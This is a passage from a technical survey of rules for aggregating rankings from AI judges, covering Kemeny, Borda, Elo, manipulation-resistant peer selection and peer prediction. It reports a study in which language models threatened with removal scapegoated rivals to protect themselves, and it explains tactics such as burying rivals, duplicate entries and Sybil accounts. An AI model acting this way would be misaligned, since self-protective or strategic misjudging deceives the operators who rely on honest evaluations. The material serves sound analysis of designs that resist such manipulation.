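Suppose that before the vote all six orders seem equally likely. Each order's probability after the vote is then proportional to $r$ raised to minus its Kemeny cost from the previous section, which ranged from 4 for A, B, C to 11 for C, B, A. An output is best if either of the two orders that begin with it is true, so the operator adds their probabilities:

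$$\text{A: } r^{-4} + r^{-9} \qquad \text{B: } r^{-5} + r^{-6} \qquad \text{C: } r^{-10} + r^{-11}.$$

A, B, C is always the most likely single order. But the other order that begins with A is A, C, B, which adds little to A's sum because all five judges ranked B above C. Both orders that begin with B fit the ballots fairly well. The sums for A and B are equal when $r^3 = r^2 + 1$, which gives $r \approx 1.466$ and a pair accuracy of about 59%. Below that accuracy, B is more likely than A to be the best output.

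| Pair accuracy | Chance that A is best | Chance that B is best | Chance that C is best | Chance that A, B, C is the true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% | 29.4% |
| 60% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% | 61.1% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 23.8% | under 0.1% | 76.1% |

So the right rule depends on how accurate the judges are and on whether the operator wants a full ranking or only a winner. For a full ranking, Kemeny is right at every accuracy in the table. For a winner, Borda's choice of B is right at 55% accuracy, and Kemeny's choice of A is right from 60% upwards. Near the threshold, the choice of rule matters so little that a slight reason to expect better work from one worker would outweigh it.

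The table also shows that the evidence for A is weak. A beats each rival by one vote. Under this model, its chance of being best is the same as after a single ballot ranking A first, because two of the three favourable ballots cancel the two unfavourable ones.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, prove that for any given number of ballots and outputs, the output most likely to be best is a Borda winner once pair accuracy is close enough to 50%. When judges are almost always right, it is a Kemeny winner. In between, finding the output most likely to be best is NP-hard, but with only a handful of outputs, a program can add up the probabilities as above. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, think that Young's calculation for the winner used a slightly different model, in which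 the true comparisons may form a cycle. With three outputs, the two models give the same answer, because fixing first place leaves only one pair to order.

The larger the panel, the closer to 50% the judges' accuracy must be for Borda to have an advantage in picking the winner. Elkind and Shah note that repeating every ballot $k$ times replaces the critical odds with their $k$th root. If fifty judges split 30 to 20 in the same way as the five did, the threshold drops from 59% to about 51%. Borda's advantage is therefore mostly limited to small panels of weak judges. Procaccia and colleagues argue that weak judges deserve the focus because any reasonable rule finds the truth quickly when judges are accurate. In their experiments, the methods designed for very noisy ballots also did better than the alternatives at more ordinary noise levels.

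Their paper grew out of an online game, EteRNA, in which thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on which few a laboratory should make. The laboratory needs only one of those few to be excellent. When votes are very noisy, the best shortlist for this purpose consists of the outputs with the highest Borda totals. At 60% accuracy, A and B each have less than an even chance of being best, but one of the two is best 94% of the time, so an operator who can check both gains a lot. If the operator instead wants the top few outputs in the right order, the optimal rule for noisy ballots changes with the length of the list, from Borda for a list of one to Kemeny for the complete ranking.

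All of this assumes a single accuracy for every pair of neighbours in the true order, which the five ballots make doubtful. The judges were unanimous about B and C but split 3–2 about A and B, as we would expect if C were clearly worse and A and B were close. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* lets accuracy vary between pairs. The most likely ranking may then differ from Kemeny's, may not put a Condorcet winner first, and can change with the accuracies the operator assumes.

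### Quality scores from pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model builds in the idea that close outputs are harder to tell apart. It gives each output $i$ a hidden quality score $\theta_i$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ depends on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}.$$

If $N_{ij}$ judges preferred $i$ to $j$, the likelihood of all the comparisons is the product of $P(i \text{ beats } j)^{N_{ij}}$ over all ordered pairs. A computer finds the scores that maximize this likelihood. Judges can give single comparisons instead of rankings.

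Elo ratings, which chess players use, follow the same formula on another scale. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $1/(1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400})$, where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An operator can update the ratings after each comparison or fit them to all the comparisons at once.

At the best-fitting scores, each output's expected number of wins equals the number it had. If every judge compares every pair, a higher score means more expected wins, so the model ranks the outputs by total wins, which is the Borda order. On the five ballots, B has 7 wins out of 10 and A has 6. The fitted model puts B about 53 Elo points above A and C about 216 below A. It predicts that a judge will prefer B to A 58% of the time, although only 40% of these judges did.

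*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five ballots, with different letters, to prove that Elo can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. How serious this failure is depends on which model of the judges is right. If quality scores govern the comparisons, B is the better estimate and the 3–2 majority for A was luck.

The model's main advantage over Borda appears when judges see different outputs. A win over a strong output raises a score more than a win over a weak one, so an output doesn't gain just by facing easy rivals. But the fit can fail when there are few comparisons, because an output that wins all of its comparisons gets an infinite score.

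Soft Condorcet Optimization, the method that Lanctot and colleagues propose, also gives each output a rating but aims for the Kemeny ranking. For each ballot that places $a$ above $b$, it adds a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}},$$

where the constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 when the ratings clearly agree with the ballot and close to 1 when they clearly disagree, so the total approximates the number of disagreements that Kemeny counts. In the Bradley-Terry model, the penalty for a contradicted vote grows without limit as the scores move apart. This holds A down on the five ballots, because two judges put C above A and none put C above B. Capping the penalty at 1 removes that handicap.

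Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest total penalty give a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed. Another output can share that maximum if the permitted range is narrow compared with the temperature. On the five ballots, A and B tie at the top when ratings run only from 0 to 2 and the temperature is 1. The usual search may also miss the lowest total because it adjusts the ratings in small steps and can stop at ratings that are only better than those nearby.

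The researchers tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and similar data. They could compute exact Kemeny rankings for the 865 sets with at most ten alternatives. For each number of alternatives, they calculated the average share of pairs that the method ordered differently from Kemeny. These averages ranged from 0 to 0.043. The highest, for six alternatives, amounts to about two thirds of one pair out of fifteen. The method was less reliable at identifying first place. Among sets that had a Condorcet winner, it missed that winner in 6% of those with nine alternatives and 44% of those with more than 500.

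An exact count is therefore safer for a handful of outputs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used the soft method to rank 16 candidates, with each game as a ballot, because an exact search would have to check about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ orders. But building up the ranking from smaller groups, as described in the previous section, would have involved only 65,536 groups.

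The method is more useful when most comparisons are missing. In simulated tournaments with twenty players, it came closer to the true order than the other rules when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. Borda did badly, partly because players who appear more often score higher. The researchers also used the rankings to predict held-out games from a set of 31,049 games of the board game Diplomacy, with 52,958 players. Each game has seven players and therefore 21 pairs, of which the soft method got 8.10 wrong on average, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. Guessing would get 10.5 wrong, so the differences between the methods are small even with this much data.

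### How many ballots each rule needs

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that under the Mallows model, no rule can recover the full true ranking from fewer ballots than Kemeny. It also calculates how the number of ballots needed grows with the number of outputs.

Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs all return the true order if the majority is right about every pair. With $m$ ballots from independent judges, each correct on a given pair with probability $p$, the chance that the majority fails on that pair is at most $e^{-m(2p-1)^2/2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. Six outputs form 15 pairs, so the chance of failing on any of them is at most 15 times this bound. At 60% accuracy, 286 ballots are enough to bring that chance below 5%. By the same bound, 360 ballots are enough for twelve outputs and 431 for twenty-four. Each doubling adds only about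 70 ballots because the number required grows logarithmically with the number of outputs. Caragiannis and colleagues show that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth.

These figures are guarantees, so fewer ballots may well be enough. The same paper's lower-bound argument shows that with six outputs and 60% accuracy, no rule can be 95% sure of the full order with fewer than 12 ballots. By the same argument, six judges ranking six outputs, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, would need a pair accuracy of at least 68%, and probably much higher. A small panel can pick a good winner without meeting this standard, but the lower places in its ranking deserve little trust.

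| Rule | Growth in ballots needed to recover the full ranking of $n$ outputs |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs | In proportion to $\log n$ |
| Borda | At most in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ |
| Counting only first places | At least exponential in $n$ |

The figure for Borda is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that Borda needs more ballots than Kemeny. The exponential figure for counting first places is a lower limit. In a ranking of ten outputs at 60% accuracy, the two worst outputs come first on only about 1.3% and 0.9% of ballots, so it takes a very large panel to tell which of them is better by counting first places. This doesn't matter if the operator only wants a winner. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work on a different model, with a single correct answer, in which counting first places performs close to the best possible.

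Judges who only name their favourites create a similar difficulty. According to *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019), recovering the full order takes exponentially many judges if every judge approves the same fixed number of outputs. If each judge instead approves a randomly chosen number, a polynomial number of judges is enough, because different ballots give information about different parts of the ranking.

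### Judges who are worse than chance, or unequal

The jury theorem reverses when judges are wrong more often than right. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 32% of the time, and 101 such judges do so only 2% of the time. The same happens to Kemeny, because if $p$ is below 1/2, the most likely true order is the one that disagrees most with the ballots. In the five-ballot example, that order is C, B, A.

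A judge who beats chance on average may still fall below it on some questions. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on seven questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other three. A single judge is right 68% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine judges is right 77% of the time, but accuracy falls towards 70% as more judges are added, because a larger panel is more likely to get the hard questions wrong. The judge in the experiment by Ji and colleagues fell below chance in this way on the medical questions where correct answers were rarest. Adding more judges like that one would make the result worse on those questions.

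When judges differ in skill and the operator knows each one's accuracy, equal votes are generally not the best use of them. For a choice between two outputs, the optimal weight for a judge with accuracy $p_i$ is the log-odds,

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

Each independent vote for an output multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that judge $i$ is right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each judge's vote has weight $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight, and a judge that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the output it chose.

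Abramowitz and colleagues give an example of five judges with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The best rule gives the first three judges weights of about 0.41 each, the fourth 0.85 and the fifth 2.2. The fifth judge outweighs the other four combined, so the rule always follows that judge and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for an equal vote. When the judges' skill is known, the most accurate rule can therefore be to rely on a single judge, which a panel is meant to avoid.

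The same weights apply to rankings. If each judge follows the Mallows model with a different accuracy, the most likely true order is the one with the smallest weighted total distance to the ballots. A majority among the judges is therefore good evidence only if their skills are similar. Suppose that in the five-ballot example the three judges who put A first are 60% accurate on pairs and the other two are 80% accurate. The weights add up to about 1.2 for A over B and 2.8 for B over A, and the most likely order becomes B, C, A.

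Operators rarely know these accuracies and have to estimate them, but rough estimates can be enough. Abramowitz and colleagues consider an assessor who sets the weights but is right only 60% of the time. The assessor estimates each judge's accuracy by how often the two of them agree, so the judge who is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 58% of the time. All the weights shrink and the best judge no longer outvotes everyone else, yet the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. If the assessor is wrong more often than right, agreeing with the assessor is a sign of error, and the good judges end up with negative weights.

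## When workers and judges have a stake in the result

The results so far assume that judges report what they think. But a judge may have an incentive to favour a particular output, perhaps because the same company built both the judge and the worker or because the winner earns a fee. The judge need not care about money, since whoever controls the judge can instruct it to favour that output.

The main result about such judges is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It covers rules that pick one winner from complete rankings without using chance. If at least three outputs can win and judges may prefer them in any order, then either one judge always decides the result, or for some set of ballots a judge can get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning,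 and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) call a rule strategyproof if no one can ever gain by being insincere, and cite the theorem as showing that no reasonable voting rule is strategyproof.

With three judges, under any rule that elects an output when two of them rank it first, a judge can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Suppose the sincere ballots form a cycle: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. No output has two first places, so suppose the tie-break picks A. The second judge, who likes A least, can submit C, B, A instead, which gives C two first places and makes it win. If the tie-break picks B or C, the judge who ranks that output last can do the same.

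Some voting rules are strategyproof in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With only two outputs, majority voting is strategyproof, because switching your vote can only help the output you like less. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is also strategyproof, but it is only as accurate as a single judge. If the outputs range from brief to detailed and every judge has an ideal length, electing the middle judge's favourite is strategyproof too. The theorem doesn't show that manipulation is common or easy. To manipulate the result, a judge usually needs to know roughly how the others will vote, so an operator should keep the ballots secret until voting closes.

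### Pushing a rival down the ballot

Suppose three judges rank A, B, C, and two sincerely rank B, A, C. Under Borda, A beats B by 8 points to 7. The two judges who prefer B already rank it first, so they can't raise it, but they can lower A by ranking it below C, a move voting theorists call burying. If both submit B, C, A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. If only one does, A and B tie at 7.

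Burying can also backfire. Suppose there is a fourth output, D, which all five judges think is the worst, and both camps bury their main rival. Three judges submit A, C, D, B and two submit B, C, D, A. C wins with 10 points to A's 9, although every judge prefers both A and B to C. Borda reportedly answered complaints about manipulation by saying that he intended his scheme only for honest people.

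Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs elect A in all these cases, because A keeps a 3–2 majority over each rival. But burying can defeat these rules too. In the section on counting rules, four of the thirteen judges ranked A, B, C, five ranked B, C, A and four ranked C, A, B, and Kemeny and ranked pairs both elected B. Suppose the five who ranked B, C, A really think B, A, C. On honest ballots, A would beat B by 8 to 5 and C by 9 to 4. By moving A to last place, the five make C beat A by 9 to 4 instead. That creates a cycle in which A's majority over B is the smallest, so both rules disregard it and elect B. All five have to take part to make B win outright, whereas under Borda four would be enough.

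### Three explanations for the same ballots

After both judges bury A, the ballots are the five used in earlier sections, with three ranking A, B, C and two ranking B, C, A. The same ballots can arise without any judge lying. Suppose only A and B compete, and A wins 3–2. B's maker then submits a second output, C, which is slightly worse than B. Honest judges place C directly below B, and B wins under Borda.

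| Explanation | What the judges think | Borda result without interference |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Two judges think A is the worst of three | B wins, 7 to 6 |
| Burying | Two judges think A is second best | A wins, 8 to 7 |
| Duplication | Three judges prefer A to B and two prefer B | A wins, 3 to 2 |

The count is the same in these cases, so the operator needs other evidence. Comparing the texts of B and C may reveal a duplicate. Written reasons may expose a judge who ranks a plainly broken output above a good one, although a skilled judge can invent reasons.

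A maker can estimate how many duplicates would be enough. Let $s$ be the share of judges who prefer B to A, and suppose every judge ranks $k$ copies directly below B. Each supporter of B then puts it $k+1$ points ahead of A, and every other judge puts A one point ahead of B. B finishes ahead if

$$s(k+1) > 1-s, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{1}{s} - 2.$$

One copy is enough with 40% support, two with 30%, and four with 20%. The maker doesn't need an ally on the panel and needs only a rough guess at $s$.

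Under the Kemeny rule, a maker can sometimes gain by copying a rival's output. In the earlier cycle of thirteen ballots, adding a copy of B changed the winner from B to A, so A's maker would have a reason to submit that copy. A's maker could do this only after seeing B, which is another reason to keep outputs hidden until all of them are in.

### How far one ballot can move the result

With $n$ outputs, a judge who ranks A first and B last gives A $n-1$ more Borda points than B. Swapping the two gives B the same advantage, so one judge can change the gap between them by up to $2(n-1)$ points, which is 10 points with six outputs and 38 with twenty. In a majority vote between A and B, the same swap moves one vote from A to B, which changes the margin by 2 regardless of the number of outputs.

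Burying uses only part of that range. A judge who sincerely ranks B first and A second already puts B one point ahead, and moving A to last place adds another $n-2$ points to B's lead. With many outputs, this is still enough to overrule a large honest majority. Suppose nineteen judges rank twenty outputs. Eighteen put A first and B second, and one puts B first and A last. B wins the Borda count by 343 to 342, although A beats B by 18 votes to 1.

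Duplicates make this worse because each one gives a friendly judge another output to place between B and A. Borda is therefore a poor choice when many outputs compete and some judges have a stake in the result. Rules based on majority votes limit one judge's influence, but a single dishonest ballot can still decide a 3–2 vote.

### Judges who rank their own competitors

Workers who also judge have a stake in the result. Even without a prize, an AI judge may judge its own work differently from others' work, and *Agents-as-Peers* found that self-evaluation and visible names both affected scores. An operator can discard each judge's assessment of its own output, but a judge can still rank its rivals lower than they deserve.

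*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which the competitors choose the winner, gives an example of three people who nominate one another for a prize. Two of them tie with two nominations each, so the prize goes to one of them at random. If one of the two has nominated the other, that person can win outright by withdrawing the nomination.

People underrate their rivals when they stand to gain from it. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in which participants prepared letters for posting and then assessed one another's work. When the assessments decided who received a bonus, participants undercounted their rivals' letters and marked down the quality. They cheated more through the quality marks, where it was less obvious. The form of the prize also affected scores in an art competition run by Balietti and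 colleagues (2016). Participants gave direct competitors lower scores when the winners had to share the prize, but not when every winner received the full prize and the number of winners was unlimited.

Some evidence suggests that language models behave similarly. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, that only one participant could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In one version, the models voted for the worst proposal. Over successive rounds, their explanations contained more scapegoating, meaning deliberately negative judgements of opponents to protect themselves. The voting results still roughly matched the models' places on a public leaderboard, which suggests that quality mattered more than strategy. Another model identified the scapegoating from the text of the explanations, so the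 finding doesn't show how many votes changed. The threat also appeared to damage the work. In persuasive essays by four models, the average factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Rules that ignore a worker's interest in winning

A rule is impartial if no participant's ballot can affect that participant's own chance of winning. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out impartial rules, because they only have to work for participants who care solely about their own success. The simplest way to make a rule impartial is to use judges who are not workers and have no connection to any worker.

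If workers must judge each other's work, the operator can split them at random into two groups. Each group picks a winner from the other, and a coin toss decides between the two winners. Workers don't vote on their own group, so they can't demote a rival in it.

The drawback is that many votes no longer count. When participants nominate one another, on average half of the nominations for the most popular participant come from the other group, and the coin picks that participant's group half the time. The winner is therefore guaranteed, on average, only a quarter as many nominations as the most popular participant. A better method puts the participants in random order and works through the list, keeping a provisional winner and counting each participant's vote only after that participant can no longer win. This raises the guarantee to half.

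If participants may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most popular participant. Suppose two participants nominate each other. At least one of them, X, wins no more than half the time. If X withdraws its nomination of the other, X becomes the only participant with a nomination, but its chance of winning stays the same because the rule is impartial. The rule therefore elects someone with no nominations at least half the time. Olckers and Walsh report better guarantees when abstaining is not allowed, and nearly perfect ones when the most popular participant has enough nominations.

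If the operator can accept having no winner, a simpler option is to have each participant nominate one other participant's output, with an output winning only if it gets more than half of all nominations. A participant who withholds a nomination from a rival may stop the rival from winning, but doesn't bring their own output closer to the threshold.

Full rankings are harder to make impartial. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) proves that, on some ballots, any impartial rule must place a participant at least a third of the list away from its Borda position at least half the time. For example, with three workers, suppose A's maker submits C, A, B and C's maker submits B, C, A. Borda puts B first if B's maker submits B, A, C, but last if B's maker submits A, C, B. An impartial rule has to give B the same chances in both cases. It can't put B first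 more than half the time and also last more than half the time, so in at least one case it misplaces B at least half the time.

That example is a worst case, because B's position depends entirely on its own maker's ballot. Kahng and colleagues also simulated 8 to 40 participants who ranked one another honestly but with errors. Their impartial methods produced rankings that agreed with the ballots almost as well as Kemeny's did. In one method, a random committee ranks everyone, and each member's place depends only on the other members' ballots. The formal guarantee for this method is of little use to a small panel, because it requires a committee of more than 1,100 for an error tolerance of 0.2.

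Aziz and colleagues simulated a competition with 130 proposals and 30 winners, modelled on a grant scheme in which applicants review one another. Their method divides the applicants into groups, has each applicant review only proposals from other groups, and uses the reviews to decide how many winners each group gets. Fixing those numbers in advance can exclude some of the best applicants. In one of their examples, everyone agrees on the best six of eighteen participants, but four are in one group, two in another and none in the third, so taking two from each group misses two of the best six.

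On average, the flexible method picked about one fewer of the top proposals than an ordinary count of the same ballots. Making the selection impartial therefore lost about one winner in thirty, compared with a count in which nobody tried to cheat. If some applicants would have cheated, the impartial method may have been more accurate overall. *PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) avoids groups by letting the number of winners vary, and reports higher accuracy than earlier impartial methods. A variable number of winners is less useful to an operator who needs exactly one answer.

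Under an impartial rule, a worker's ballot can't affect its own result, so the worker has no reason to lie to improve that result. But it also gains nothing by reading the other outputs closely, and it may still vote to help an ally.

### Paying judges for agreement

An operator usually doesn't know which ballots are good, so it can't pay for quality directly. It can instead pay judges for agreeing with the consensus, which discourages careless judging. Suppose honest judges pick the better of two outputs 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two honest judges then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, while a judge who guesses agrees with an honest one half the time.

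Such payments, however, reward judges for predicting the majority. Suppose B comes from a strong worker, so every judge thinks there is an 80% chance that B is better than A before reading either output. Each judge then reads both and has a 75% chance of correctly identifying the better one from the reading alone. A judge whose reading favours A should still expect a 54% chance that another judge's reading favours B. Voting for B therefore earns this judge more, even though the reading is useful evidence for A. If every judge reasons this way, they all vote for B whatever they read, and their votes provide no information about the two outputs.

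Aziz and colleagues compare a consensus bonus in the grant scheme to John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", in which players try to guess what the others will choose. Without communicating, the judges could all favour the longer output, or the one listed first, if each expects the others to do so. This is an equilibrium, because no judge can then increase its reward by switching alone. Agreement among judges who are rewarded for agreeing is therefore weak evidence that the winning output is right.

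An operator who can check a few outputs independently has a better way to pay judges. Olckers and Walsh describe a method for student grading in which the teacher marks some assignments and also gives them to all the students to mark. The students don't know which ones the teacher has marked, so they have a reason to grade every assignment carefully. An operator could likewise mix in outputs of known quality, as long as the judges can't recognise them.

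### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also compares judges with one another. The operator treats each judge's vote as a forecast of another judge's vote and pays for the forecast's accuracy, not simply for agreement. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by giving their true probabilities. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with the method.

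In the example above, a judge should give a 46% chance that another judge's reading favours A if their own reading favours A, and a 29% chance if their own favours B. The operator therefore treats a vote for A as a forecast of $q = 0.46$ and a vote for B as $q = 0.29$. The judge earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if the other judge votes for A, and $1-q^2$ if the other votes for B. The table gives the average payment.

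| Other judges | This judge's reading favours | Payment for voting A | Payment for voting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.751 | 0.720 |
| Honest | B | 0.764 | 0.795 |
| Always vote B | Either | 0.784 | 0.917 |

If the other judges are honest, a judge earns the most by being honest too, even if it expects to be in the minority. But if the others always vote for B, it earns the most by doing the same. Every judge then earns 0.917, more than the average of 0.780 when everyone is honest. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note that honesty typically isn't the highest-earning equilibrium in the original method, but show that a slight change to the method can generally make it so.

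Another approach is to pay judges for mutual information, which measures how much one judge's report reveals about another's. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that distorting a report can't increase this quantity, so a judge can't earn more by lying. A judge who votes for B every time earns nothing, even if all the other judges do the same. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a different design with a similar effect.

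The original method also requires the operator to know the probabilities behind the forecasts, such as the 80% and 75% in the example. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) describe a method without this requirement in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*. They also prove that a large class of such methods can't pay judges strictly more for voting honestly than for agreeing to swap the labels, voting A whenever they mean B and B whenever they mean A. The swapped votes are just as informative about one another, but they select the wrong output.

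Even when peer prediction works, it rewards honest reports whether or not they are correct. Judges who share a mistaken belief can report it honestly and receive the full reward. They may also find it easier to compare the answers' lengths than to check the reasoning. If they all do so, their reports predict one another perfectly, and a method that compares only their reports can't detect that they didn't check the reasoning.

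The payment also has to outweigh any other stake the judge has. In the example, a judge gains only 0.03 on average by being honest, so a modest bribe could change the vote. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013), by Fischer and Klimm, suggests combining peer prediction with impartial rules. The impartial rule removes a worker's interest in its own victory, and the payment gives the worker a reason to judge others honestly.

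### One party with many accounts

All these methods assume that different accounts belong to different parties. In a Sybil attack, one party runs several accounts under false identities to gain extra votes or entries. Suppose fifty honest judges rank twenty outputs, and all put A first and B second. Under Borda, A leads B by 50 points. Each false ballot with B first and A last reduces the lead by 19, so three are enough to make B win. In a majority vote between A and B, the attacker would need 51 false accounts.

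False accounts also defeat the other protections. A worker with a second account can vote for itself whenever the two accounts are placed in different groups. Accounts run by one party can earn agreement payments by confirming one another's votes. A limit of one output per maker doesn't prevent duplicates if a maker can register twice.

A counting rule can't solve this from the ballots alone. It could give less weight to similar ballots, but accurate judges also submit similar ballots, and an attacker can add random differences. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies an especially powerful attack, in which malicious voters work together and know the rule, the honest votes and the outputs' true quality scores. If there are as many malicious voters as honest ones, they can vote exactly as an honest panel would if a different order were true. The ballots then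 support both orders equally well, and no rule that treats all judges alike can identify the honest half.

The operator therefore needs to check identities separately from counting votes. It can admit only judges whose owners it knows, or charge a fee for each account. A fee makes an attack more expensive, by an amount that depends on the voting rule. In the example with fifty honest judges, the attacker pays three fees under Borda and 51 under majority voting. The operator can also weight votes by the size of a deposit. Splitting one deposit among ten accounts then gains nothing, but wealthy parties can buy influence openly. A test of ability, such as the one used by Fortytwo, a network whose nodes both answer and judge, keeps out weak judges. But one party can pass it many times with copies of the same capable model, so the operator still has to limit the number of accounts or make each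 one costly.

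## Experiments that combine rankings from AI judges

The theorems in the earlier sections apply to judges whose errors follow a known pattern. The errors of real AI judges may not, so researchers check a panel's result against a reference, such as a public leaderboard, an answer key or a set of program tests. Some experiments use the panel to rank models over many questions. Others use it to pick an answer to one question, which is what an operator with a single task needs.

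### Six models rank one another's answers

In the experiment described in the first section, Gao and colleagues compared eight counting rules on the same ballots. The six models were three versions of GPT-4o and three of Claude, all from 2024. The judges' instructions listed three criteria, such as accuracy, logical consistency and fluency, and required a full ranking without ties.

Two of the rules, Dodgson's rule and instant-runoff voting, have not appeared in earlier sections. Dodgson's rule ranks first the output that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring outputs, across all ballots, to become a Condorcet winner. On the five ballots from the earlier sections, A needs none, B needs one and C needs four. Instant-runoff voting removes the output with the fewest first places, passes each of its ballots to the next remaining output on that ballot, and repeats. Suppose four judges rank A,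 B, C, two rank B, C, A and three rank C, B, A. The rule removes B first, B's two ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4, even though B is the Condorcet winner.

For each benchmark, the table gives the Kendall's tau between each ranking and the reference (Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models), averaged over the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Best single judge | Borda | Dodgson | Kemeny | Instant-runoff |
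|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenOverall (mixed questions written by GPT-4) | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.370 | 0.362 | −0.237 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.517 | 0.563 | 0.560 | 0.597 | 0.464 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.312 | 0.339 | −0.124 |
| GPQA (hard problems) | 0.459 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0.497 | −0.045 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.501 | 0.483 | 0.518 | 0.548 | −0.080 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.447 | 0.464 | 0.549 | 0.538 | 0.004 |
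| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.607 | −0.043 |
| Creative Writing | 0.368 | 0.338 | 0.406 | 0.424 | −0.153 |

Kemeny beat the best single judge on all eight benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.09, while Borda did so on only four. On GenOverall, the Kemeny ranking put about 4.8 of the 15 pairs in a different order from Arena, compared with 5.3 for the best judge.

A gain of half a pair is small, but an operator wouldn't know beforehand which judge was best. The six judges' average tau on GenOverall was 0.19, so the panel did much better than a judge picked at random would have. The best judge also changed with the subject. The November version of GPT-4o came closest to Arena on four benchmarks and the May version on the other four, although the paper's text lists the November version as closest on every benchmark except GenOverall.

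The evidence that Kemeny is the best rule is weaker. Kemeny had the highest mean on six benchmarks and Dodgson on two. On GenOverall, the mean taus for Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson are within 0.022 of one another. Each rule's tau had a standard deviation of about 0.35 across the 50 questions, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.05. The differences between the rules are less uncertain than that because the rules share the same ballots, but the paper doesn't test those differences.

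Gao and colleagues also tested a rule they call Kendall aggregation, which they describe as equivalent to Kemeny when every ballot is complete. The two rules' means differ by 0.028 on average, about half of Kemeny's average lead of 0.055 over Borda. This gap gives a rough idea of how much the implementation alone can change the results. The means could differ because some ballots were incomplete, or because several rankings tied for best and the programs broke the tie differently. The paper also gives two different mean Pearson correlations for Kemeny on GenOverall, 0.367 and 0.436.

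Kemeny aggregation raised the average tau, but its tau had a higher standard deviation across questions than the best single judge's on six of the eight benchmarks. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that aggregation is more stable from question to question than single judges are.

Instant-runoff did worse than every individual judge on six benchmarks, including GenOverall. Its one good result, on GSM8K, can't be right as printed, because the quartiles in the same table allow a mean of at most about 0.40. The handling of ties may explain the poor results. With six ballots and six outputs, several outputs will often get no first-place votes, so the lower part of the ranking depends on a tie-break, which the paper's description of the rule doesn't include. A programming error could also explain why the combined ranking doesn't agree with Arena even though the individual judges do.

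### What agreement with a leaderboard measures

The Arena ranking is the same for every question in a benchmark. If the model in last place gives the only correct answer to a question, a panel that ranks this answer first gets a lower tau. Perfect judges would therefore score below 1, and nobody knows how far below. A judge could also score well by recognising each model's style and ranking the models by reputation.

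Gao and colleagues also averaged the Kemeny rankings over each benchmark to get one overall ranking of the models. They compared this with a ranking by the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Tau with Arena, ranking by accuracy | Tau with Arena, averaged Kemeny rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CEval | 0.138 | 0.467 |
| GSM8K | 0.086 | 0.867 |
| GPQA | 0.298 | 0.733 |
| MMLU | 0.894 | 0.733 |
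| Creative Writing | no answer key | 0.867 |

They conclude that Kemeny matched human preferences better than accuracy did on all benchmarks. By their own figures, accuracy did better on MMLU.

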